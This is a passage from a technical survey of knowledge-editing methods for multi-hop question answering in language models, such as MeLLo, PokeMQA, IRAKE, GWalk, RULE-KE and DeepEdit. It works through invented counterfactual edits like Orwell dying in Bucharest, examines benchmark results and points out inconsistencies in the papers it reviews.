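| In which continent did George Orwell die? | Europe | George Orwell died in the city of Bucharest | No | Europe |

In the first row, the retrieved fact is unrelated to who wrote the book, and the model correctly ignored it. MeLLo always returns the closest sentence, however distant, so the model has to ignore an irrelevant edit whenever a sub-question concerns an unedited fact.

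In the second row, the search found the right edit, but the model still gave the old answer. The sub-question asks for a continent and the edit names a city. The unedited model places Bucharest in Europe, so an edit saying that someone died in Bucharest is compatible with the old answer. The two conflict only in combination with the second edit, which places Bucharest in North America. MeLLo retrieves one sentence at a time, and nothing in this sub-question would lead the search to a fact about Bucharest.

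Asking in which city Orwell died would have avoided the problem. The model would have answered London, the edit would have changed that to Bucharest, and the next sub-question, about Bucharest, would have brought up the second edit. Wang and colleagues attribute the failure to the unhelpful sub-question, and add that MeLLo cannot recover from such an error because it never goes back to an earlier step.

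### A trained test of relevance

Gu and colleagues see a more general weakness in MeLLo, which uses one prompt to make the model break up the question, answer the parts and detect conflicts. They argue that a handful of examples is not enough to teach the model to detect conflicts reliably. Their method, PokeMQA, moves the conflict check to two small classifiers outside the model.

The method defines the scope of an edit narrowly, as the set of single-hop questions that ask directly for the edit's object, in any wording. For the edit about Orwell's death, "In which city did George Orwell die?" and "Where was Orwell when he died?" are in scope. For each stored sentence t and sub-question q, a classifier g(t, q) estimates the probability that q lies in the scope of t. If a sentence is classified as in scope, the program shows it to the model, which takes the answer from it. Otherwise, the model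 answers from its parametric knowledge. The program therefore doesn't need to get a tentative answer first and check whether a stored sentence contradicts it.

PokeMQA uses two classifiers because accuracy and speed pull in different directions. The first embeds the sentence and the sub-question separately and scores them by the distance between their embeddings, which is fast enough to discard most of a large memory. The second reads the two texts together, which is slower and allows a closer comparison, and chooses among the few candidates left. Gu and colleagues train each by minimising

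L = −log g(t, q) − E[log(1 − g(t, q′))]

where q is a question that belongs to t, q′ is a question drawn at random from the same training batch, and E is the average over such draws. The first term rewards a high score for the matching pair, and the second penalises high scores for mismatched ones.

Classification accuracy was a poor guide to when to stop training, because nearly all possible pairs of questions and sentences are mismatched and a classifier can score well by rejecting almost everything. Gu and colleagues therefore add two measures, the success rate and the block rate. The success rate is the share of questions for which the right sentence scores at least as high as every other. The block rate is the share for which every wrong sentence scores below 0.5.

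PokeMQA also helps the model with the first sub-question, when it has the least context. A program finds the main entity in the question, looks it up in Wikidata and adds a short description, such as "Messi, a human". In our example, it might add that 1984 is a novel, which would at least stop the model from treating it as a year.

The classifiers remove one of MeLLo's weaknesses, but they would not correct the answer to the Orwell question. "In which continent did George Orwell die?" does not ask for the object of the stored edit, so a classifier working as intended should reject the edit, and the model would again answer "Europe". The classifiers also need training data, which Gu and colleagues took from MQuAKE. That benchmark has only 37 kinds of relation, and Zhong, Lu and colleagues question how far the advantage extends beyond it.

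### Edit skipping

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Knowledge Edit Skipping in Multi-hop Question Answering with Guided Decomposition*, use the term "edit skipping" for a failure in which the model answers without using a stored edit that the answer depends on. One cause is that people can express the same fact in many ways. The other is that the model breaks the question into parts that are broader or narrower than the facts in the memory.

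A question can be split into pieces that are too coarse. Suppose the question is "Where was the current First Lady of the United States of America born?" and the edit memory contains the fact that the president is Donald Trump. A model may generate the subquestion "Who is the First Lady of the United States?" and answer it from what it learned in training. This subquestion merges two hops, from the country to its president and from the president to his wife, and the edit applies to the first, which the model never wrote out separately. The Orwell failure has the same form, since the question about the continent merges the city where he died with that city's location.

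A question can also be split too finely. Another question asks for the political leader of the country of origin of *Danse Macabre*, and the edited fact is that the work was created in France. If the model's first subquestion is who wrote *Danse Macabre*, the next may be about the writer's country. That is a reasonable way to find out where a work comes from, but it doesn't use the edited fact.

A better similarity measure cannot solve this on its own, because the decomposition never produces the sub-question that would match the edit. Liu, Zhu and colleagues therefore designed IRAKE to search first and use the result to guide the decomposition, whereas MeLLo and PokeMQA decompose the question before searching.

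IRAKE stores every edit together with the question it answers. It retrieves the few edits closest to the whole multi-hop question, and the model selects any that would help with the next step. IRAKE then shows the model the stored question for a selected edit, but not the new fact. Liu, Zhu and colleagues leave the fact out because it often contradicts what the model learned in training, and they expect the conflict to disrupt its reasoning. Once the model has written a sub-question, a second, stricter search looks for the edit that answers it.

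The original question may contain enough information only for the first hop, so after each answer the model rewrites it to include what it has learned. In our example, the question after the first hop would become something like "In which continent did George Orwell die?" MeLLo failed on this sub-question, but here it serves only as a search query. It should retrieve the Bucharest edit, whose stored question, "In which city did George Orwell die?", then prompts the model to find the city before the continent.

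IRAKE also guides the model with a library of questions already solved correctly. If one of them is similar enough to the new question, the program adds its full decomposition to the prompt as an example.

Guidance can also mislead the model. Suppose the memory contains an edit about the writer of *Danse Russe*, stored with the question "Who wrote Danse Russe?" This looks relevant to the question about *Danse Macabre* and may push the model towards generating the sub-question "Who wrote Danse Macabre?", which skips the edit the question depends on. IRAKE therefore saves an unguided version of the reasoning on a stack whenever guidance has shaped a sub-question. If the sub-question leads to an edit, the program clears the stack. If the model reaches a final answer and the stack is not empty, no edit has been used since the stack was last cleared, so the program returns to a saved state and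 continues without guidance.

This rule treats an unused edit as a sign of error, which suits benchmarks where every question depends on at least one edit. In a working system, most questions would depend on none, and the program may repeat reasoning that was already correct. The rule also misses searches that return the wrong edit, because any edit clears the stack. Still, in the IRAKE paper's own tests on Llama-3-8B with all edits in memory, IRAKE answered 55.2% of multi-hop questions correctly, compared with 36.8% for PokeMQA, which suggests that skipping edits accounts for many failures.

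### Storing edits as a graph

Edit skipping is a failure to find a relevant fact. The opposite failure, retrieving an irrelevant one, does more damage as the memory grows, because more sentences might resemble a sub-question by chance. Zhong, Lu and colleagues found that existing methods often fail by retrieving an unrelated edit for a sub-question that needs no edit.

MeLLo's search returned the wrong edit in two examples. For "Who is Twitter's CEO?", it returned an edit that made Steve Jobs the chief executive of CBS Corporation, although the memory also contained the edit that named Parag Agrawal as Twitter's. For a sub-question about where the film *Premam* originated, it returned an edit that changed the place where Carnatic music was created to Poland. The model had correctly answered "India", but it then generated a sub-question about the capital of Poland.

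The mistakes happen because a sentence embedding represents the subject, relation and object together in one list of numbers. Two sentences about chief executives can therefore have similar embeddings even though they concern different companies. An edit about the wrong subject is useless, however well the relation fits.

GWalk, an alternative from Zhong, Lu and colleagues, stores the edits as triples in a graph, with entities as points and relations as labelled arrows between them. The program extracts the subject of the question, and the model lists the relations to follow from there. For each relation, the program looks for the subject among the entities in the graph. If it finds a close enough match, it checks whether an arrow with a similar relation leaves that point. If one does, the entity at the other end replaces the model's own answer. If either check fails, the program keeps the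 model's answer. The result becomes the subject for the next relation.

An edit about CBS fails the first test when the question is about Twitter, however similar the relations are. GWalk still uses embeddings to match names and relations, with a threshold for each, so it can confuse two people with similar names or miss an unusual nickname. But an irrelevant edit has to pass both comparisons, and GWalk can return no match, which MeLLo could not.

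Lu, Zhou and colleagues use a similar graph in KEDKG, the method described in *Knowledge Editing with Dynamic Knowledge Graphs for Multi-Hop Question Answering*, with trained classifiers to recognise the subject and the relation. KEDKG also handles facts that change twice. If a store of sentences gives Paris as the host of the next Olympic Games and someone later adds a sentence about Los Angeles, the store contains both, and the model may find only the older one or report a contradiction. KEDKG looks up the subject and relation, deletes the old triple and inserts the new one. This is right for the host of the next Games but would be wrong for relations that allow several objects, since a person who gains a second occupation does not necessarily lose the first.

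A graph does little to prevent edit skipping. If the model breaks the Orwell question into "author" and "continent of death", GWalk finds Orwell in the graph but no arrow for a continent, and the model answers "Europe". If the threshold is loose enough for "continent of death" to match "city of death", GWalk returns Bucharest as the continent. A graph also restricts what an editor can store. Zhong, Lu and colleagues acknowledge that some facts cannot practically be reduced to triples and that some questions do not divide neatly into sub-questions.

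### Consequences that nobody stored

The memory often lacks some of the new facts that a question needs, although it has contained them all in the cases so far. Cohen and colleagues give the example of Lionel Messi's move to Inter Miami, which also changes his league and his country of residence. An editor who stores the transfer may not think to store those changes. They define the ripple effect of an edit as the set of triples that a model has to add, change or delete to reflect the world after the edit. The size of this set varies enormously. Moving Rome from Italy to France would change the location of the Colosseum, the language of the city and much else, while giving the musician Prince a new sibling would change relatively few other facts.

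The RippleEdits benchmark tests six kinds of consequence that an edit can have. Its paper illustrates them with an edit that makes a man named Nicholas Carminowe a sibling of Prince.

| Criterion | What should hold after the edit |
|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Prince is a sibling of Nicholas Carminowe |
| Compositionality I | The professions of Prince's siblings include Carminowe's |
| Compositionality II | The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records include Carminowe |
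| Subject aliasing | Prince Roger Nelson has the same new sibling |
| Preservation | Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sibling |
| Relation specificity | Prince's mother is the same as before |

ICE, with its single "Imagine that" sentence, did better than every weight editor in the comparison. On LLaMA, it beat ROME by 29 points, averaged over the three parts of the benchmark. With GPT-3, it scored 82.8% on recent facts, including 100% for the first kind of composition and 33.3% for logical generalization. Cohen and colleagues read a sample of GPT-3's replies to the logical generalization questions and found that 49% were non-answers such as "unknown" or "a mystery".

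These scores come from a model that already has the right edit in its prompt. A method with a large edit memory has to find the edit first, and ripple effects make that harder. If an edit changes who a man's mother is, the answer to "Who are his siblings?" depends on that edit. But the question does not ask for the object of the stored fact and may not closely resemble it. PokeMQA's definition of scope excludes such a question. GWalk would find the man in the graph but no arrow for siblings. The model then answers from parametric knowledge, and the edit has no effect.

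Adding the implied facts to the memory in advance would let an ordinary search find them. KEDKG does this on a small scale. It extracts two facts from the invented edit "The author of *Misery* is Richard Dawkins", one giving the book's author and the other giving a notable work of Dawkins, so that a search can start from either the book or Dawkins.

### Deriving implied facts with rules

*Leveraging Logical Rules in Knowledge Editing* (Cheng, Ali and colleagues, 2024) derives implied facts more systematically. Its method, RULE-KE, adds facts to the memory before any question arrives, so it can work with MeLLo, PokeMQA or a weight editor. It first runs an existing program, AMIE-3, over Wikidata to find rules of the form "if these relations hold, so does that one". Each rule has a support value between 0 and 1 that indicates how likely it is to be true.

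Suppose that Tom leaves Amazon for Twitter, and that the editor stores only the new employer. One of the rules is

company(x, y) ∧ owner(y, z) → boss(x, z)

which means that if x works for company y and z owns y, then z is the boss of x. RULE-KE compares the relation in the edit with each relation on the left of the rule and multiplies the highest similarity by the rule's support. If the similarity is 0.9 and the support 0.8, the product is 0.72, and the program applies the rule if that exceeds a chosen threshold.

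The edit matches the first condition with x as Tom and y as Twitter, which leaves z unknown. The program first searches the edit memory for a new owner of Twitter, in case another edit has changed that too. If it finds none, it queries a language model, which outputs "Elon Musk". Both conditions are now met, so the program stores the conclusion, boss(Tom, Elon Musk). When someone asks who Tom's boss is, the search finds this fact directly, so the model no longer has to infer that the question depends on Tom's employer.

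Cheng and colleagues report that RULE-KE produced relative gains of up to 112.9% for memory-based methods and up to 92% for weight editors. Their experiments include a new benchmark they built to contain many questions of this kind.

The example also shows how rules go wrong. The owner of a large company is an ordinary employee's boss only in a loose sense, and Tom would more likely name his team leader. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the rules are not always valid and so weight them by support, but even a rule with high support has exceptions. The missing link may also come from a language model's parametric knowledge, which is what knowledge editing is meant to correct. If the model is wrong about the owner, its error enters the memory as an edited fact, and later stages will enforce it just as they would a genuine edit. And if Tom changes jobs again, someone has to notice that the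 entry about his boss depended on the old job.

Rules also work less well in reverse. If the edit changes Twitter's owner instead of Tom's employer, it matches the second condition, and the program has to work backwards to find x, which could be any Twitter employee. RULE-KE looks for a specific entity, so it would update one employee's boss, although the rule implies thousands of changes.

### Describing the event behind the fact

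Liu, Yu and colleagues argue that a single triple often leaves the consequences of an edit open. Rule-based methods depend on those consequences being definite. For example, an edit that places the Eiffel Tower in Tokyo could mean either that the tower is now in Japan or that Tokyo is now in France, so the edit alone doesn't settle which country the tower is in.

They call the old knowledge that an editor holds fixed the deduction anchor, A, and everything that follows logically from A and the edit E together the editing boundary, B(A ∪ E). An empty anchor makes the boundary too small, because without "Tokyo is in Japan" nothing follows about the tower's country. Keeping every old fact that does not directly contradict the edit makes the boundary inconsistent, because "Tokyo is in Japan" and "the Eiffel Tower is in France" both remain and, with the edit, put the tower in two countries. In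 classical logic anything follows from a contradiction, so the edited system would have to accept every statement as true.

Language models do not reason so strictly, but Liu, Yu and colleagues predict a milder version of the same effect. If a model counts as knowing an answer only when it gives that answer a probability above one half, it cannot know two incompatible answers at once, and it may end up knowing neither. They tested this by telling models that one city is near another in a different country, then asking which country the first city is in. The models became less certain, and those that reason better tended to lose more certainty. This may partly explain why GPT-3 declined to answer so often in the RippleEdits test.

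RippleEdits contains an example of this ambiguity. Cohen and colleagues expect Prince's mother to stay the same when he gains Carminowe as a sibling. But they also give a rule that a person's mother is the mother of his sibling, which would make Carminowe's mother Prince's mother as well. Both readings are defensible, but a rule-based program has to choose one, and the triple doesn't determine which.

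To address this, Liu, Yu and colleagues store a description of the event that caused the change. For example, a short report that engineers took the Eiffel Tower apart and rebuilt it in Tokyo makes it clear that the tower moved and the city did not. The researchers had GPT-3.5 write such descriptions for edits from CounterFact, and found that models were markedly more certain when given the description than when given the bare fact. This is weaker evidence than a gain in accuracy, since a detailed story can also make a model more confident in a wrong answer.

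A description also gives a search program more to match, because it mentions people, places and circumstances that a triple leaves out, but it takes up more of the prompt. Some edits also have no plausible event to describe. Liu, Yu and colleagues removed edits that could not happen in the future, which would presumably have excluded Bucharest's move to North America. This limitation matters little for real news, which usually arrives as an account of an event.

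Even a good description does not answer every question, and a model should reply "I don't know" to those it leaves unanswered. Liu, Yu and colleagues wrote one such question for every edit and trained Llama-2-7B to recognise them, so their method, Self-Edit, does not use a frozen model. In question answering, the trained model identified 32% of the unanswerable questions, and fewer than a third of its "I don't know" replies were correct.

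## Checking each reasoning step: the DeepEdit method

Even when a search finds the right edit, the model may still give the old answer, as text-davinci-003 did on the Orwell question. When DeepEdit's program finds an edited fact that fits, it writes the fact directly into the chain of reasoning as the next step, so the model has to continue from there.

### A whole step as the unit of decoding

Most earlier work on constrained decoding acted on single tokens. FUDGE, which Yang and Klein proposed in 2021, adjusts each token's probability with a classifier that estimates whether the text will have a desired property. Such methods need the model's next-token distribution, and researchers have mainly used them to control vocabulary, sentiment or style.

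Wang and colleagues instead use a complete reasoning step, such as "George Orwell died in the city of Bucharest", as the unit. The program draws up a short list of candidate sentences at each step, because there is no fixed vocabulary of sentences. The list contains the sentence the model would write next and a few sentences from the edit memory. The program then picks one and appends it, much as an ordinary decoder appends a token.

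The program works without the model's output probabilities, but it requires an interface that can continue an unfinished chain of reasoning. Few commercial interfaces still allow this.

The program also needs a whole sentence to check for a conflict with an edited fact. The words "George Orwell died in", for example, don't show whether the next word will be wrong. Working with whole sentences makes control coarser, because the program can keep or replace a sentence but cannot repair part of it.

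The prompt contains worked examples in a fixed format. One asks for the capital of the country where Plainfield Town Hall is located. Its solution gives the country, then the capital, then "Washington, D.C. is the answer", with a # sign after each step but the last. The program uses the # signs to separate the steps and the phrase "is the answer" to recognise an answer.

### The four constraints

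A candidate has to satisfy four constraints before it can join the chain. The violations in the table are invented for the Orwell question.

| Constraint | Rule for a candidate step | A step that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Conciseness | It does not repeat an earlier step | "The writer of 1984 is George Orwell", for the second time |
| Coherence | It connects with the step before it | "Bucharest is in North America", straight after the step that names Orwell |
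| Receptiveness | It does not conflict with an edited fact | "George Orwell died in London" |
| Pertinence | It bears on the question | "George Orwell was born in India" |

Wang and colleagues word the conciseness rule as "Every step is identical", but they must mean that every step should be different, since they give the rule's purpose as removing loops. Loops are a real danger in this design because the edited fact nearest to the model's reasoning in one round may well be the nearest in the next round too, and without the rule the program could insert it again.

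A program could check for repetition by comparing strings, but the other three rules concern meaning. Wang and colleagues treat each check as a yes-or-no classification of a pair of sentences. The coherence check, for example, decides whether two steps are relevant to each other. Training a classifier for each rule would take data and time, so they use four prompted verifiers. Each verifier is the same language model that generates the reasoning. Its prompt contains a few pairs that satisfy the rule and a few that break it, drawn at random from MQuAKE.

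None of the rules requires a step to follow logically from the one before. "George Orwell died in Bucharest" and "Bucharest is the capital of Romania" are relevant to each other, and the second is somewhat relevant to a question about continents, so a model could accept it and then reason from Romania to Europe. The program prevents this only if it finds the edit about Bucharest and chooses it instead.

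### The algorithm

In pseudocode, with the default of N = 2 retrieved facts, the procedure is:

```
chain = worked examples + question
repeat at most r times:
    step = the model's next step, given chain    (temperature 0)
    if step states the answer:
        return the answer
    facts = the N edited facts nearest to step, nearest first
    for each fact in facts:
        if all four verifiers accept fact:
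            add fact to chain
            go to the next round
    add step to chain                (no fact was accepted)
```

To measure nearness, the program turns each sentence into an embedding with BERT, an older and much smaller language model. It then searches for edited facts near the step the larger model has just generated. That step is the larger model's prediction of what is useful next, so an edited fact close to it is likely to concern the same subject. Even a false step makes a good query. For example, "George Orwell died in London" differs from the edit that corrects it only in the city.

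DeepEdit always chooses an accepted edited fact over the model's own step, on the grounds that the step is already part of the model's knowledge and the edited fact probably is not. Between two accepted facts, it chooses the nearer one.

Wang and colleagues leave it unclear whether the verifiers test the model's own step. They describe the verifiers as testing all N + 1 candidates (the retrieved facts and the generated step), but their printed algorithm tests only the retrieved facts and falls back on the generated step when none passes. The difference affects what the constraints can guarantee. Under the printed version, if a verifier wrongly rejects the Bucharest edit, "George Orwell died in London" goes into the chain without any check for receptiveness. If the verifiers do test the model's step and reject that as well, the program has nothing to add, and the algorithm does not cover that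 case.

### The Orwell question, round by round

With DeepEdit, text-davinci-003 produced the correct chain for the question that MeLLo failed on. The table reconstructs this process. The steps added to the chain come from the paper, but the discarded steps in rounds 2 and 3 are plausible guesses at what the model would have written.

| Round | Step the model generates | Edited fact accepted | Step added |
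|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The writer of 1984 is George Orwell | None | The model's own |
| 2 | George Orwell died in London | George Orwell died in Bucharest | The edited fact |
| 3 | Bucharest is in Europe | Bucharest is in North America | The edited fact |
| 4 | North America is the answer | No search | None; the program stops |

In round 1, the search returns both edits because the example has only two. The edit about Orwell's death doesn't repeat or conflict with anything, and it is clearly relevant to the question. Only the coherence constraint can exclude it, because no earlier step has mentioned Orwell. If the verifier accepted it, the chain would begin with Orwell's death and would probably still end at North America. The answer would count towards multi-hop accuracy, but the chain would be wrong by the hop-wise measure because its first hop would be missing.

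Round 2 shows why DeepEdit can succeed where MeLLo failed. Suppose the model had skipped the city and written "George Orwell died in Europe", as it in effect did under MeLLo. The nearest edit would still be the one about Bucharest. MeLLo checked only whether that edit contradicted the model's answer, whereas DeepEdit checks whether it would make a good next step. It would, so the program replaces "Europe" with "Bucharest", and the model then has to work out the continent.

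The same thing happens in another of the paper's examples, which asks which country the sport played by Tyronn Lue, a basketball player, comes from. One edit changes his position to flanker. Under MeLLo, the model answered that his sport was basketball, judged that the retrieved edit did not contradict this, and ended with the United States. DeepEdit's chain goes from Lue to flanker, then to cricket, and then to the Netherlands, the right answer under the edits. In both examples, the edit is more fine-grained than the step the model would have taken, and inserting the edit forces the chain to pass through it.

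This protection works only if the model reaches the search and the search finds the edit. If the model writes "Europe is the answer" in round 2, the procedure ends before the search.

### The cost of the search

When more than one candidate is valid, a program could use breadth-first search to follow all of them in parallel, but the number of chains to extend grows exponentially with the number of hops. With c valid candidates in each round and h hops, it is on the order of c^h, so three candidates and four hops give 81 chains. DeepEdit follows only the preferred candidate. In the best case, where every round adds a step needed to answer the question, it takes on the order of h rounds. Each irrelevant step adds an extra round, up to the limit r.

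Wang and colleagues compared DeepEdit with breadth-first search and MeLLo on the three- and four-hop questions of MQuAKE-3K, a random sample of 3,000 instances from MQuAKE. On a server with three A6000 graphics processors, DeepEdit took far fewer reasoning steps and less generation time than breadth-first search. It also took much less time than MeLLo. They attribute this to DeepEdit's shorter output, which keeps only the chain of reasoning.

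It is unclear whether those timings include the verifier calls. Checking two facts against four constraints takes up to eight verifier calls per round, in addition to the call that generates the step. A four-hop question could therefore take 37 calls, including the one that produces the answer. The program can skip some calls by dropping a fact as soon as one verifier rejects it. The number of calls still grows linearly with h, but a developer who pays for each call to a commercial model would notice the difference between one call per round and nine.

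### Results in the authors' tests

The fourth version of the DeepEdit paper reports results on three sets of questions: MQuAKE-3K; MQuAKE-2002, which leaves out instances whose reference answers conflict with other edits; and MQuAKE-hard, which has 429 four-hop questions with an edit at every hop. The table gives multi-hop accuracy as a percentage. "100" means the edit memory held the edits from 100 instances, and "all" means it held the edits from the whole set.

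| Model and method | 3K, 100 | 3K, all | 2002, 100 | 2002, all | Hard, 100 | Hard, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat, MeLLo | 16.3 | 10.8 | 17.1 | 11.8 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat, DeepEdit | 27.6 | 11.2 | 29.5 | 12.9 | 14.5 | 7.0 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, MeLLo | 29.9 | 20.0 | 31.2 | 25.1 | 3.7 | 1.6 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, DeepEdit | 47.2 | 38.0 | 60.1 | 53.7 | 51.3 | 48.0 |
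| text-davinci-003, MeLLo | 32.2 | 25.6 | 33.5 | 27.8 | 4.7 | 2.3 |
| text-davinci-003, DeepEdit | 49.1 | 38.8 | 60.9 | 54.8 | 52.0 | 49.2 |

DeepEdit beat MeLLo by a wide margin in every test on the two OpenAI models. The simpler in-context methods did worse than both. With GPT-3.5 and edits from 100 instances of MQuAKE-3K, ICE scored 16.1% and IKE 15.5%.

The Llama-2 results are less favorable to DeepEdit. It scored 27.6% against MeLLo's 16.3% with the smaller memory, but 11.2% against 10.8% with the full one, a difference of about twelve questions in 3,000. Wang and colleagues call the improvement with a full memory significant, but it hardly is for Llama-2 on this benchmark. Llama-2's weaker verifiers probably accept more of the near matches in a large memory.

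GPT-3.5 with DeepEdit did slightly better on MQuAKE-hard than on MQuAKE-3K, even though MQuAKE-hard's questions are meant to be the most difficult and MeLLo's accuracy drops sharply on them. This is partly because conflicting edits invalidate some reference answers in MQuAKE-3K. MQuAKE-2002 has no such conflicts and averages 2.7 hops per question. If each hop succeeded equally often and independently, DeepEdit's 60.1% accuracy on MQuAKE-2002 would mean about 83% success per hop, and its 51.3% on MQuAKE-hard about 85%. The same calculation for MeLLo gives 65% and 44%.

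So the extra edits made each hop much harder for MeLLo but no harder for DeepEdit, probably because DeepEdit has a fixed preference for edited facts. When every hop has an edit, that preference is always right, and the model never has to supply a fact of its own. The benchmark therefore favors methods that insert edits by default over those that have to detect conflicts. Its scores are weak evidence of performance on questions that mix new and old facts, which are more common in practice. Liu, Zhu and colleagues also got far lower scores for DeepEdit on MQuAKE-hard when they retested the method with newer models.

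### Questions that no edit should affect

Because DeepEdit prefers edited facts, it could spoil answers that should stay the same. To test this, Wang and colleagues filled the memory for each question in MQuAKE-3K only with edits from other instances. GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct answered 55.7% of the questions correctly by itself, 55.5% with DeepEdit and 54.2% with MeLLo.

A net loss of 0.2 points is six questions in 3,000. DeepEdit might have made more than six right answers wrong while correcting some wrong ones, so the totals do not establish locality.

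Wang and colleagues say that edits from other instances would not change the right answer, but they also found that such edits invalidate the reference answers of 998 instances in the same benchmark. If all the other edits had been in memory, a method that followed them faithfully should have lost more than six questions. Perhaps the memory for each question was small, or they removed the edits that would have changed the answer.

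A second test uses CounterFact with all edits in place. It includes neighbourhood prompts, which concern facts whose answer matches an edited fact's old answer. If an edit changes Orwell's place of death from London to Bucharest, a neighbourhood prompt might be about someone else who died in London. The test includes two weight editors.

| Llama-2-7B-chat | Accuracy on neighbourhood prompts (%) |
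|---|---|
| Unedited | 85.3 |
| DeepEdit | 84.1 |
| MeLLo | 82.7 |
| MEMIT | 80.9 |
| MEND | 57.8 |

DeepEdit lost 1.2 points and MEMIT lost 4.4. The prompts concern single facts, so there are only one or two chances for the verifiers to accept a wrong edit, fewer than in a longer reasoning chain.

### What each constraint contributes

Wang and colleagues also removed one constraint at a time, testing on MQuAKE with edits from 100 instances. They report 49.1% accuracy for the full method with GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, but in their main results that model scored 47.2% and text-davinci-003 scored 49.1%. The simplest explanation is that the model is mislabeled, but the baseline could be wrong instead, so the table shows the loss from both baselines.

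| Constraint removed | Accuracy (%) | Loss from 49.1 | Loss from 47.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 42.9 | 6.2 | 4.3 |
| Receptiveness | 45.2 | 3.9 | 2.0 |
| Conciseness | 46.1 | 3.0 | 1.1 |
| Pertinence | 46.6 | 2.5 | 0.6 |

Coherence contributes most whichever baseline figure is correct. If the baseline was 47.2%, the contributions of conciseness and pertinence shrink to about the size of the sampling error, which is 0.9 points for 3,000 questions. The paper's text and table also disagree, less seriously, about DeepEdit's advantage over MeLLo on MQuAKE-hard. The text gives twelvefold for text-davinci-003 and tenfold for GPT-3.5, while the table gives elevenfold and fourteenfold. These discrepancies don't undermine the main comparison, but they are a reason not to rely on small differences.

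If the verifiers tested only retrieved facts, removing the receptiveness rule would have almost no effect, because an edited fact can hardly conflict with the memory it came from unless two instances contain incompatible edits. Yet removing the rule causes a loss of two to four points. This suggests that in the experiments the program also applied the rule to the model's own step, which matches the description of the method but not the printed algorithm.

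Even without the coherence constraint, DeepEdit scored at least ten points more than MeLLo. No single constraint explains most of the advantage. Wang and colleagues report no run with all four constraints removed, and none that keeps the verifiers but drops the preference for edited facts. It is therefore unclear how much of the gain comes from checking the steps and how much from the simpler step of searching with the model's own sentence and pasting the result into the chain.

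### How accurate the verifiers need to be

DeepEdit keeps a fact out of the reasoning chain if a verifier rejects it, but the verifier is a language model and can be wrong. To measure how often, Wang and colleagues sampled 4,000 pairs of sentences from MQuAKE that satisfied the constraints, and 4,000 negative pairs whose sentences came from different instances. Llama-2's verifiers were right about 80% of the time and GPT-3.5's more than 90%. For coherence, their accuracy was 77.9% and 91.5%, respectively.

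Verifier errors would compound quickly if the program tested one candidate per step and any error ruined the chain. Suppose each of the four verifiers is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent. All four are then right about a candidate with probability 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66, and a four-step question would succeed with probability 0.66⁴ ≈ 0.19. With 80% accuracy, the figures are 0.41 per step and 0.03 over four steps. But on MQuAKE-hard, where every question has four hops, GPT-3.5 answered 51.3% correctly and Llama-2 14.5%. Some of the wrong answers also came from failures of the search and of the model's own reasoning, so verifier errors must account for only part of them.

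The assumption that every error is fatal is false, because an unsuitable fact must pass all four verifiers to be accepted. If each verifier errs independently with probability 0.1, a fact that breaks only one rule is accepted with probability 0.1 × 0.9³ ≈ 0.07, and one that breaks two rules with probability below 0.01. But a single mistaken rejection excludes a suitable fact, which would happen about a third of the time. Requiring four approvals therefore keeps out most bad edits but also rejects many good ones. This tradeoff suits a question that depends on no edit, and it may explain why DeepEdit lost almost nothing when the memory held only other questions' edits.

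The program can also accept an edit it rejected earlier. If it rejects the Bucharest edit and adds "George Orwell died in London", the next search may retrieve the edit again, and the verifiers may accept it because the preceding step now mentions Orwell's death. The chain would then contain both cities and could still reach North America.

The errors are probably not independent either. If all four verifiers failed on exactly the same candidates, the chance that a candidate got four correct verdicts would be 0.9 instead of 0.66, and the chance over four steps would be 0.66 instead of 0.19. The measured 51.3% lies between 0.19 and 0.66. Some overlap is likely, because the verifiers are one model with four prompts. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that even different models tend to make the same mistakes, especially when they share a developer or a base architecture.

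Although overlap among the verifiers helps DeepEdit, overlap between the verifiers and the generator hurts it. A verifier matters most when the model's own step is wrong, but a model that strongly predicts that Orwell died in London may also reject a sentence about Bucharest as not belonging in the chain. Using a different company's model as the verifier may not make the checks much more independent if both are leading models. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) compared models that judge which of two answers is better. On RewardBench, a standard test for such judges, leading models from different providers had a mean error correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between two of Google's Gemini models. The mean was 0.07 for pairs of a leading model and an open-weight model, though the open-weight judges were less accurate. These results may not apply to checking reasoning steps,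 which is a different task.

The accuracy test is probably too easy. Its negative pairs are sentences from different instances, which usually have nothing in common, whereas DeepEdit's verifiers have to judge the facts in memory that most resemble the model's step. For example, an edit about Orwell's place of burial is much harder to reject than one about cricket. The negative pairs also fit only some of the constraints. Unrelated sentences break coherence, but they don't repeat or contradict each other, so it is hard to see how they could violate conciseness or receptiveness.

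### Wrong chains that the search cannot leave

DeepEdit saves time by stopping at the first answer, but no verifier examines that answer. As soon as the model writes a sentence of the form "Europe is the answer", the program returns it without a search. This could happen in the first round, and DeepEdit would then amount to asking the unedited model. Unlike IRAKE, the program does not check whether the chain has used any edited fact.

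The preference for edited facts fails in a different way. Suppose the memory also holds an invented edit that Orwell worked in Toronto. In round 2 the search might return it along with the Bucharest edit. The program tests the nearer fact first and adds it if the verifiers accept it, without comparing the two. "George Orwell worked in Toronto" follows naturally from a step about Orwell and contradicts nothing in the memory. It also concerns a place, so a lenient verifier may accept it as pertinent to a question about continents. The chain would then continue from Toronto to North America, which happens to be the right answer but for the wrong reason. If the edit had placed Orwell in Cairo instead, the chain would have reached the wrong answer, Africa, and the verifiers would still have accepted every step.

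Simon and Ewetz (2025), in *Knowledge Editing for Multi-Hop Question Answering Using Semantic Analysis*, criticise DeepEdit and similar editors on this ground. They argue that such methods are prone to illogical chains and irrelevant edits, and that none can ensure that the hops come in the order the question requires. This is a little harsh on DeepEdit, since its coherence constraint tests each step against its neighbour, but nothing compares the whole chain with the structure of the question. Their own editor, CHECK, first extracts the list of relations and labels the input and output of each as a person, place or thing. "City of death" takes a person and returns a place, so it can follow "writer" but not "continent". The labels would catch hops in the wrong order but not the Toronto error, because "place of work" also takes a person and returns a place.

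A search that could return to earlier steps might recover from such mistakes. On the project page, Wang and colleagues describe a version of DeepEdit that does this. A local verifier tests the candidates, and the program stores all those that pass on a stack. A global verifier then checks the whole chain. If the chain fails, the program takes another candidate from the stack and continues from there. The algorithm in the paper's fourth version has no stack. It commits to one candidate in each round, which makes it a greedy search despite the "depth-first" in its name. Like MeLLo, which Wang and colleagues had criticized for this, it never returns to an earlier step.

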